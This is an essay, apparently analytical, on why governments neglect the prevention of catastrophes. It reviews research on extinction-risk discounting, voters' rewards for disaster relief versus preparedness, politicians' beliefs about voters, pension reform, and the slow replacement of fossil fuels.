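Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. Surveys by Coleman and colleagues only partly support this. Americans gave the issue a low priority, but their estimates of extinction risk were close to the specialists', so they can't have given it a low priority simply because they thought extinction much less likely than experts do.

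Posner's own calculations are rough. In his book *Catastrophe*, he valued a life lost to a very unlikely disaster at only $50,000, while Wiener notes that the US government was using about $7 million to assess health regulations. But the low figure makes his case for asteroid defence stronger. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) reports estimates that asteroids kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people a year on average, almost all of them in the largest and rarest impacts. Even at $50,000 per life, the expected loss is $50 million to $500 million a year, far above the $4 million that NASA was spending on mapping. Mapping would be worth the money even if it prevented only a small share of those deaths.

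Parson agrees that the risks Posner examines deserve more effort, but he thinks the case for each depends on arguments specific to that risk and not on Posner's general method. Wiener argues in his review that people can imagine more catastrophes as they consider lower probabilities, so no government could prepare for them all. He adds that precautions can themselves be dangerous. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit Earth.

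### Does the risk of extinction make people less willing to prevent it?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the danger of a catastrophe itself makes prevention less attractive, whereas the explanations so far take the value of prevention as given. Someone who may not live to enjoy a future benefit has a reason to prefer benefits now. If people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they should therefore become more impatient and invest less in anything with later benefits, including the prevention of extinction.

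Their model leaves out every other reason for discounting. M is the yearly probability of extinction, m is a person's yearly probability of dying from some other cause, and b is the birth rate. The discount rates are approximately:

selfish individual: r = m + M

dynasty: r = m + M − b

A dynasty here is a family line whose members value their descendants' wellbeing as much as their own. If births replace deaths, m and b cancel out and the dynasty's discount rate is just M. Children can carry on the family after a parent dies, but not after extinction.

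Suppose m is 1.25 per cent, the population is constant, and people raise their estimate of M from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The selfish individual's discount rate rises from 1.35 to 2.25 per cent, and the dynasty's from 0.1 to 1 per cent. For the dynasty, the present value of a $100 million benefit in 50 years falls from about $95 million to $61 million.

This reasoning works well for a sea wall, which is useless if nobody is left behind it. But a measure that lowers M makes the future itself more likely. Growiec and Prettner accept that their paradox does not hold if people believe a measure will reduce the risk of extinction. That is a large exception, since anyone who proposes such a measure presumably thinks it would work.

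Some of the paradox remains if the danger is permanent. With a constant yearly risk M, humanity can expect to last about 1/M years. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 1 to 0.9 per cent, extends the expected future from 100 to 111 years. In a more dangerous world, the same cut from 10 to 9.9 per cent extends it from 10 to 10.1 years, a gain of about five weeks.

If the danger is temporary, the starting level of risk can matter much less. Suppose the danger lasts one year, and humanity can expect another 10,000 years if it survives. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points then adds ten years to humanity's expected future, whether the risk was 1 per cent or 10 per cent. If the danger lasts ten years and the same cut applies each year, it adds about 92 years when the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and 39 when it starts at 10 per cent. The gain is smaller at 10 per cent because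 humanity then has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving the decade.

The effect on impatience is probably also too small to explain much neglect. The American public's median estimate of 5 per cent for this century amounts to about 0.07 per cent a year, and the Chinese respondents' 15 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discount the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, and economic models that use about 5 per cent. Adding 0.2 percentage points to either rate would rarely change a decision. The training experiment by Coleman and colleagues showed no sign of the effect either. The training more than halved people's estimates of extinction risk without meaningfully changing their priorities. But the researchers did not design the experiment to test this, and the training itself could have hidden a change.

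### Thorstad's argument and the replies

Some philosophers believe both that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the first belief undermines the second. His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same extinction risk r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. This equals the value of five centuries if the risk is 20 per cent, and of a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

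Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, so the gain is:

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent, because a higher risk makes the threat more urgent but also shortens the future that survival would secure. *High risk, low reward* shows that a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20 per cent than when it is 0.2 per cent. Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable than this one raises the value of any cut, but much more when risk is low.

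As in the yearly example, the result changes if the danger is temporary. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, in multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
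| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who both have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. One faces this risk for a weekend and should spend heavily on surviving it. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that humanity's period of danger will be short, because new technology made the risk high and technology will keep advancing. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds their accounts short on detail. Greater unity between nations, for example, might make governments consider the security of all humanity instead of only their own citizens. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, this would make extinction risk at most twenty times as important, which is far too little to support the argument. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced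 AI could end the danger.

Critics have focused on the assumption that risk stays constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, starts from the Stern Review's estimate that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the post's author considers much too pessimistic. Humanity may face some risks only once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, and other risks may turn out not to exist. The author puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues more generally that even a modest chance of near-zero risk in the future makes the stakes very large again.

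The table shows how much the value of cutting the risk depends on whether the risk later falls. If the risk stays at 20 per cent forever, the cut is worth about 0.1 centuries. For someone who is 95 per cent confident of that but sees a 5 per cent chance that the risk will drop to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, the expected value is about 8 centuries, or 80 times as much. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure, and the forum post's author calls the 5 to 10 per cent figure a subjective judgement.

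Even if Thorstad is right about the distant future, a government should not ignore extinction risk. He disputes that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable but allows that it may still be valuable. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that they all die saves eight million lives on average. At Posner's very low figure of $50,000 per life, that is worth $400 billion.

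## Do voters and politicians discourage preparation?

Posner points out that politicians will probably leave office before a rare disaster happens, but this discourages preparation only if nobody rewards them for it in the meantime. Voters could re-elect a president for strengthening a levee years before a flood. Natural disasters are a good test of whether they do, because researchers can separate preparedness (spending before a disaster to reduce its harm) from relief (spending afterwards to repair the damage).

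### Relief wins votes

The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 across U.S. counties and similar units. The study excluded Alaska because it does not report election results by county.

Healy and Malhotra used the programme codes in federal spending records to separate relief from preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, planning for hurricanes and earthquakes, and grants to reduce future damage. They totalled each kind of spending over the three years before an election. They left out a large firefighting programme that grew after the 11 September 2001 attacks, because much of it was aimed at countering terrorism, but including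 it barely changed the results.

Counties that receive a lot of relief may differ from others in ways that also affect how they vote. Healy and Malhotra therefore looked at changes within each county over time, and controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote share of the president's party. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The same increase in preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. The estimate was slightly negative, with a margin of error that allows a gain of at most about 0.1 points.

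Federal budgets also favored relief over preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops, and the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53. The pursuit of votes may be only part of the reason. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that relief grew partly because critics of the government's response to a 1989 earthquake and a 1992 hurricane had focused on the failure to help victims.

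### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Favouring relief over preparedness is costly only if preparedness reduces damage. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1 per cent more spending was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105 per cent reduction is about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, which works out to $7.37 of damage avoided within a single four-year cycle for each dollar spent.

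A levee lasts longer than four years, though it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent a year, or 17 per cent over a cycle, and wear of 6 per cent a year, which they converted to 26 per cent. Adding up the savings from all future cycles gives:

total saving per dollar = $7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

With an interest rate of 7 per cent, the total would be about $11. The statistical uncertainty matters more than the choice of rate, because the standard error on the 0.105 figure implies a total from about $3 to $27. Preparedness pays for itself even at the bottom of that range.

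The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Counties also tend to receive money after an unusually bad disaster, when damage would have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra included earlier damage in the comparison to account for this, and the estimated effect fell by about a fifth. They calculate that if new projects worked as well as old ones, spending an extra $1 per person in the 2000 cycle would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off.

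### Why relief might pay better

Healy and Malhotra offer several explanations for the difference in votes. Relief often arrives as a cheque, while preparedness spending mostly goes to things a whole community shares. The media cover rescues more than drainage works. The benefit of preparedness may arrive when another president is in office, and nobody can see the damage it prevented. Voters may also care little about the future.

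Some of these explanations fit the data poorly. Spending over the three years before an election had about the same effect as spending in the last year alone, so voters did not seem to forget early relief. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term also earned no reward, which Healy and Malhotra take as evidence against the explanation that credit comes too late. That test is weaker than it looks, because even if a president finishes a levee within one term, voters see it work only when the river rises, which may be later.

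Healy and Malhotra found that direct relief payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore have ignored preparedness spending because it did not pay them directly, rather than because it came before the disaster. Healy and Malhotra could not test this, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

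The emergency itself may also help the incumbent. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025), a preprint on US mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021, reports that a disaster in the same quarter as an election raised the incumbent's vote share by more than 6 percentage points. Disasters earlier in the term had no such effect. If the finding holds up, voters are shortsighted about crises, even if not about relief payments.

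Election returns cannot show whether voters are indifferent to preparation or unaware of what the government has done. A county whose residents want better flood defences, but never hear that Washington paid for some, would vote the same way as a county whose residents do not care. The returns therefore do not establish Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters "seem interested only in the cure".

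### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked Americans directly about their preferences in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveying 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They define prevention as both preparedness and measures that make disasters less destructive. Respondents were warned that more spending might require higher taxes, and on average they supported spending on prevention slightly more than spending on relief. When respondents to the 2021 survey had to choose a priority, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Most Republicans, most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

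People often give agreeable answers to questions they have never thought about, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that these views were real. Before the survey mentioned either kind of spending, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30 per cent of people mentioned prevention and 33 per cent mentioned relief. They also presented nine arguments for prevention and ten for relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sides. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55.

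The candidate experiment is the most directly relevant to the election data. Each person judged a governor seeking re-election who had either raised spending on prevention or declined to, and then judged one who had faced the same choice about relief. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It increased the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

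Everyone in the experiment learned what the governor had done and had little else to think about, which removed the main obstacle that prevention faces in a real campaign. The survey also defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which sounds better than what most preparedness can deliver. A levee, for example, cannot prevent a storm and may go unneeded for decades. The 69 per cent figure might have been lower if people had pictured money spent on protection against a flood that never came.

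Ballot measures avoid some of these problems because voters decide on real money. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures put eleven of them to voters at general elections, and nine of those (82 per cent) passed, compared with 75 per cent of legislatures' general-election proposals on all subjects over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73 per cent. Legislatures may also choose moments when they expect to win, such as the aftermath of a disaster. Still, the results show that many voters will pay for preparedness when they vote on it as a separate question. Texans approved $800 million for flood mitigation, and Californians passed a flood-protection bond in 2006 with 64 per cent of the vote, slightly more than the 60 per cent support in a poll two weeks earlier.

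### Experience and information

Living through a disaster may not make people want more preparedness. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports a survey in which 2,618 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who had suffered from a disaster gave no more to preparedness than others did. Records of damage and injuries in respondents' counties gave the same result as their own accounts. General patience predicted the answers better, although the most patient third gave only about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

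In an experiment, before participants divided the money, Bechtel and Mannino told some of them that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness by $5.25 million, from $44.4 million. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally.

In a second experiment, people rated their support for a dam that would save $20 million each time a river flooded, about once every ten years. Average support was 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. Cutting the price by six-sevenths raised support by only five points, which fits the weak response to numbers in the experiment on drowning birds. Support was fairly high at either price, so this weak response did not turn people against the dam.

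Researchers disagree about how to read these answers. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain opposition to preparedness, and they stress that the typical person gave it slightly less than half of the money, 48 per cent. Gilens and colleagues point out that this is far more than the government gives it. Federal spending from 1985 to 2010 favoured relief by about thirty to one, which left preparedness with about 3 per cent. The comparison overstates voters' support for preparedness a little, because people with no opinion can easily split an imaginary budget in half. Still, the survey's bias would have to be enormous to account for a 45-point gap.

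### Wanting prevention without rewarding it

The election results and the surveys are compatible, because a policy wins votes only if people know about it and care enough to change their vote. Suppose half of voters hear about a relief programme and 4 per cent of them switch to the incumbent because of it, so the incumbent gains 2 percentage points. Suppose also that voters care twice as much about preparedness, and 8 per cent of those who hear about it switch. If only 5 per cent of voters hear about it, the incumbent gains just 0.4 points. A researcher who looked only at the votes would wrongly conclude that people prefer relief.

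How strongly voters support preparedness matters too. A family will remember the cheque that replaced its roof, but may not know that a levee kept its house dry. In presidential elections, preparedness also has to compete with the economy, healthcare and other issues. Ballot measures and surveys about disasters let voters consider it separately, which may be why both show more support for it than presidential elections do.

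Distrust could also keep voters from rewarding preparedness. *Preventing Prevention*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, presents a formal model in which voters have reason to worry about how officials use prevention money. Suppose a levee costs $10 million and would save $30 million if it goes where it is needed, but nothing if the governor has placed it to please a friendly contractor. Voters cannot tell which is the case before a flood. Anyone who thinks the chance of a useful levee is below one in three is right to oppose it, however much they care about the future. Relief spending after a flood is easier to judge, because the need is plain and the recipients can say whether the money arrived.

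On this account, voters are behaving sensibly, and better oversight would do more than teaching them the value of preparation. Other researchers have found some support for it in experiments where people had to rely on a leader to prevent a disaster. Gilens and colleagues found less support. Their respondents considered the risk of corruption and waste a weaker reason to prefer relief than several others, and those with low trust in government still put prevention first. But people can favor prevention in general and still doubt a particular governor's project, and distrust may matter more when they judge a specific project.

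### What politicians believe about voters

Officials who think the public wants disaster relief have little reason to advertise their work on preparedness. In a 2022 study, the political scientists Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor compared what state legislators believed about voters with what voters wanted. Legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's brief on the study, but voters wanted more money for both relief and preparedness. After learning what their state spent, people on average wanted it to spend about six times as much on each, Gilens and colleagues report. Respondents probably didn't think hard about the taxes this would require, but they clearly don't favour relief alone.

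This misperception affects spending more directly than citizens' underestimates of each other's concern, because legislators write the budgets. Correcting it might not be enough, because the legislators also gave more weight to public support for relief than to support for preparedness. They might still favour relief if they knew that voters wanted both equally.

Politicians' low opinion of voters extends beyond disasters. In *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, Lucas, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) asked 982 national and regional politicians and more than 12,000 citizens in 11 countries, including Canada, Germany and Israel, the same eight questions about how people vote. Each question asked them to place themselves between two views on a scale from 0 to 10. On whether voters focus on the short or the long term, politicians were on average more than a point closer to the short-term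 end than citizens. When the researchers grouped people by their answers to all eight questions, nearly three-quarters of politicians, but about a third of citizens, fell into a group that sees voters as poorly informed, self-interested and focused on the short term.

The study did not test whether politicians or citizens judge voters more accurately. Politicians think about voters for a living, and citizens may flatter themselves. But if they were doing so, one would most expect them to call voters knowledgeable more often than politicians did, and they did not. Politicians may also be right that preparedness will not win the next election, as Healy and Malhotra's evidence suggests, but wrong to infer that their constituents do not want it.

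Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to affect their policy choices. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024) surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians over three years and gave them a local problem with a short-term and a long-term solution. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were more likely to choose the short-term solution. Changes in the immediate cost of the long-term solution also affected the politicians' choices, but the nearness of the next election had no detectable effect.

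The last finding fits poorly with the idea that elections make politicians shortsighted, since electoral pressure should grow as polling day approaches. Politicians may feel that pressure throughout their term, or their general beliefs about voters may matter more than how close the election is. Their preferences may shape those beliefs rather than the reverse, because a politician who likes quick fixes may find it convenient to think that voters demand them. The choices were also hypothetical, so the politicians did not risk losing their seats.

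### When governments do invest

If voters rarely reward preparation, why do governments ever pay for distant benefits? Alan Jacobs addresses this question in his 2011 book *Governing for the Long Term*, which compares decisions about public pensions in Germany, Britain, the United States and Canada. Pensions suit the question well because a government can either collect only what it needs to pay today's pensioners or make a policy investment by collecting more now and building up a fund for the future.

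Jacobs argues that a government makes such an investment only if three conditions hold. First, its leaders must feel electorally safe, meaning that they do not expect voters to punish them for the immediate cost, though they need not expect a reward. Second, they must expect the policy to bring a large enough long-term benefit to society. Third, they must have the institutional capacity to adopt it over the objections of organised groups that would bear the cost and would rather shift it to others.

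Canada, for example, raised pension contributions from 5.6 per cent of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9 per cent in 2003 and put the extra money into an investment fund. Official projections had shown the rate passing 14 per cent by 2030 without reform. The federal government and the provinces had to agree on the change, which spread the blame, and the governing party faced a divided opposition.

The US Congress made its major pension reform in 1983, when Social Security was months from being unable to pay full benefits. By then every option would have angered someone, so raising taxes carried less additional political risk. Congress also scheduled a gradual rise in the retirement age from 65 to 67, to begin almost two decades later.

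Even where voters posed no threat, politicians could decide against an investment because they doubted it would last. German governments had built up pension reserves from 1889, but inflation and war destroyed them, and later policymakers doubted that a fund could keep its value. In Britain in the 1920s, officials feared that a large fund would tempt later politicians to spend it. American planners wanted a reserve in 1935, but Congress began to undo their plan in 1939 by postponing a tax increase and paying benefits sooner. The British fear was therefore reasonable, and it can also apply to a stockpile or an emergency fund.

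Organised groups decided the outcome of pension reform in Britain in the 1980s. The Thatcher government proposed to abolish the state's earnings-related pension and make people save privately. Employers and much of the pensions industry objected, partly because workers would have had to pay for current pensioners while also saving for themselves. The government settled for cutting future benefits.

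Four countries are too few to show that all three conditions are necessary, and a historian who knows the outcome can usually find a reason why leaders felt safe or unsafe. Pensions are also an easier case than most, because actuaries can forecast the number of pensioners decades ahead and nearly every worker expects to draw a pension. Nobody can say which town will flood or when, so even a government that feels electorally safe may doubt that preparedness will bring any benefit. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that fear of losing votes is not the main obstacle to disaster preparedness, since they found no clear electoral penalty for it. The federal programmes cost less than $200 million a year, which was probably too little for most voters to notice.

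### The weak link

People in the United States want a much larger share of the budget to go to preparing for natural disasters than now does, and they usually approve such spending when they can vote on it directly, so voters' preferences are probably not what limits preparation. Ignorance of how well preparedness works is not a convincing explanation either. Telling people about its benefits shifted about 5 per cent of their hypothetical budget, while the gap between their preferred and actual shares was roughly nine times as large.

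A better explanation may be that voters don't know what officials have done. That would account for why voters reward prevention in an experiment but ignore it in an election. It would also make politicians' beliefs self-confirming, because officials who expect no credit for preparedness don't publicise it, voters never hear of it, and the next election seems to prove the officials right.

Clearing debris after a hurricane is easy to see, but voters did not reward that collective relief either. If they mainly reward money they receive themselves, publicity for levees may win fewer votes than the survey experiment suggests. In that case, voters want preparation but this has little effect on which candidate they choose, and politicians weaken the effect further by assuming that voters don't want it.

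A federal programme of the late 1990s called Project Impact came close to testing whether voters reward preparation they know about. It gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and it involved local businesses and residents, so people were more likely to know about it. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 per cent higher in those counties than elsewhere. The government did not choose the communities at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Healy and Malhotra also roughly estimate that a political incentive only one-eighth as strong as the one for relief would be enough to add $1 per person to preparedness spending, which would have been an increase of more than 60 per cent in the 2000 cycle.

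## Why has replacing fossil fuels taken so long?

Disaster preparedness has few organised opponents, but the owners, workers and customers of the fossil fuel industry would all lose something if the world stopped using fossil fuels. The history of energy should therefore contain evidence of organised opposition as well as of free-riding and electoral incentives. Cost is also a strong and innocent explanation for the delay, because the alternatives were far more expensive for most of that history.

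### What scientists and oil companies knew

Governments could foresee the danger of global warming by about 1979, though not its exact size. The physicist John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide traps heat in 1859, and the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm if the amount in the air doubled. Charles Keeling's measurements, which began in 1958, showed that the gas was building up. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that a doubling would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that hardly changed for the next 40 years.

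Oil companies did some of the research themselves. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by scientists at Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections. The study compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. Ten of the 16 matched the observed trend within the margin of error. When the study adjusted for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels, 12 matched.

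They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast that the temperature would not change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no change)

A projection's skill score is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the error of a forecast of no change. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.15°C is wrong by 0.05°C and a forecast of no change is wrong by 0.20°C, so the projection scores 75 per cent. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent, and those from models that company scientists built or ran averaged 72 per cent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

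ExxonMobil's scientists thus understood global warming about as well as anyone did. Their knowledge was also available outside the company, since five of the twelve documents were published papers and four of the projections came from other scientists. But in 2000, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the science was too uncertain for reasonable predictions, although his own scientists had been reporting good ones since the early 1980s. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still called the main drivers of climate change uncertain in 2013. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check their numbers against the documents.

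It is harder to say how much delay public doubt about climate science caused. Doubt probably mattered most in the United States, where it gave politicians a respectable reason to oppose regulation. Germany still burned a great deal of coal for decades while its governments accepted the science, so doubt cannot be the whole explanation.

### When clean energy was expensive

Economists compare power sources by their levelised cost, which is the discounted lifetime cost of building and running a plant divided by the discounted amount of electricity it produces. The 2025 costs below come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The falls since 2010 come from Zawya's *$480bln fossil-fuel costs avoided by renewable energy boom in 2025*, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

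| Source | Cost in 2025 ($ per MWh) | Fall since 2010 | Implied cost in 2010 ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 44 | 89% | 400 |
| Onshore wind | 33 | 71% | 114 |
| Offshore wind | 78 | 63% | 211 |

Suppose each megawatt-hour of coal power cost $70 in 2010 and released about a tonne of carbon dioxide. Replacing coal would then have cost $330 per tonne avoided with solar power and $44 with onshore wind. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of damage worldwide. An earlier US government estimate, which used a 3 per cent discount rate, was about $51. By either estimate, wind was already worth building in 2010, but solar was not worth building for the emissions it avoided that year.

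Estimates from the 1990s were lower still. The economist William Nordhaus's early climate models recommended a carbon tax of only a few dollars a tonne. A government that trusted them had good reason to reject an expensive transition, but it still had reason to charge a small tax. A few northern European countries introduced carbon taxes in the early 1990s, but most other countries did not. President Clinton proposed a broad energy tax in 1993, and the Senate reduced it to a small increase in the tax on motor fuel.

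Rich countries roughly halved their public spending on energy research in real terms between the early 1980s, when oil prices began to fall, and the late 1990s, so they do not seem to have been simply waiting for cheaper technology. Much of the later fall in solar costs came from mass production, which Germany, Japan and others helped to start by subsidising panels when they were still poor value. Those subsidies look expensive for the emissions they avoided at the time, but much better if one includes the cheaper panels that everyone could buy afterwards. Most of that benefit went to other countries.

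France showed that a country could replace fossil fuels in power stations before wind and solar became cheap. After the 1973 oil crisis, it built enough nuclear reactors to supply about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. It did so for energy security, and nuclear power had its own costs and opponents.

Fossil fuels raised living standards, and this is a serious defence of replacing them slowly. Coal power brought electric light, refrigeration and factory work to hundreds of millions of people in China and India. A poor country that chose these over a small reduction in distant warming was not being short-termist, and it could not reasonably have been expected to pay $400 for solar power. But rich countries could afford more insulation, more efficient cars and a modest carbon price, which were all available decades ago. The defence excuses much of the growth in fossil fuel use in poor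 countries, but much less of the delay in rich ones.

### After the price fell

In 2025, more than 90 per cent of new large renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could, according to Dardour and colleagues. The figure covers only projects that developers chose to build, presumably in favourable places. The comparison also uses levelised cost, which does not account for when a plant produces power. Timing matters because solar panels produce nothing at night.

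Batteries have made solar power's intermittency less of a problem. At sunny sites, solar power with enough storage to run around the clock costs $54 to $82 per MWh, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal power in China and more than $100 for new gas power globally, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). Cloudier countries with dark winters will pay more.

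Emissions have nevertheless barely fallen. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than the year before. The uncertainty range, reported in Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026), runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not have fallen. Oil accounts for most of the projected decline, probably because the conflict with Iran raised prices and cut supply. Coal emissions are projected to rise by 0.6 per cent.

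Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. They have to meet all of it before they can replace any of the fossil fuel already in use. China's emissions, the largest of any country, are falling by 0.9 per cent, while India's are growing by 4.4 per cent. To bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Countries' planned measures would cut them by at most 15 per cent, according to UN figures in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026).

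### Carbon prices and subsidies

A carbon price makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit, either by taxing them or by requiring them to buy permits. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 such policies. They cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Two years earlier, coverage was 24 per cent, according to S&P Global's *Global carbon pricing coverage hits 28% as compliance demand triples* (2025).

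Official carbon prices overstate what polluters pay. Governments collected $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, only about $7 for each tonne covered, partly because they give many firms free permits. Averaged over all emissions, that is about $2 a tonne, a small fraction of either US estimate of the damage each tonne causes.

Many governments also make fossil fuels cheaper. Suppose a litre of petrol costs $0.80 to supply and does $0.50 of damage through air pollution and warming, but the government keeps the price at $0.60. Economists call the $0.20 shortfall in the supply cost an explicit subsidy and the $0.50 of unpriced damage an implicit one. Only the explicit subsidy has to come out of someone's budget. The International Monetary Fund's widely quoted estimate of $7 trillion in fossil fuel subsidies in 2022 includes both kinds. The explicit part was $1.3 trillion, in a year when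 fuel prices were unusually high. The International Energy Agency, which counts subsidies differently, put consumer subsidies at $620 billion in 2023.

The IMF's figure for unpriced damage depends on the value its economists put on a lost life and a tonne of carbon, so it is much less certain than the figure for explicit subsidies. But a large share of that damage comes from local air pollution, which mostly harms people in the country that burns the fuel. Free-riding on other countries therefore cannot explain why a government leaves harm to its own citizens, such as lung disease, out of the price of fuel.

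Explicit subsidies are hard to remove for a different reason. Drivers notice a price rise the same day and may not believe the government will spend the savings on them. Nigeria partly restored its petrol subsidy in 2012 after two weeks of strikes and protests, and France abandoned a fuel tax increase in 2018 after the yellow vest protests. In both cases, the main resistance came from ordinary consumers rather than a few rich companies.

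### Do countries wait for one another?

In a 2020 article, *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. If free-riding were the main obstacle, one might expect governments to hold back until others act and to retreat when others do. Drawing on policy data, archives and interviews, Aklin and Mildenberger argued that governments instead adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty is in force.

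The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, is a good test of whether countries hold back because others do. The United States rejected it in 2001, which gave the others an excuse to leave. The European Union, Japan and others ratified it anyway, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after its government had changed but the behaviour of other countries had not.

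Recent events follow a similar pattern. President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement for a second time in January 2025, but India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have since introduced new carbon prices, Reuters (2026) reports. Canada, however, ended its federal charge on fuel in April 2025, the main reason the world's carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. The opposition had campaigned against the charge for years, and the new prime minister, Mark Carney, dropped it weeks before an election.

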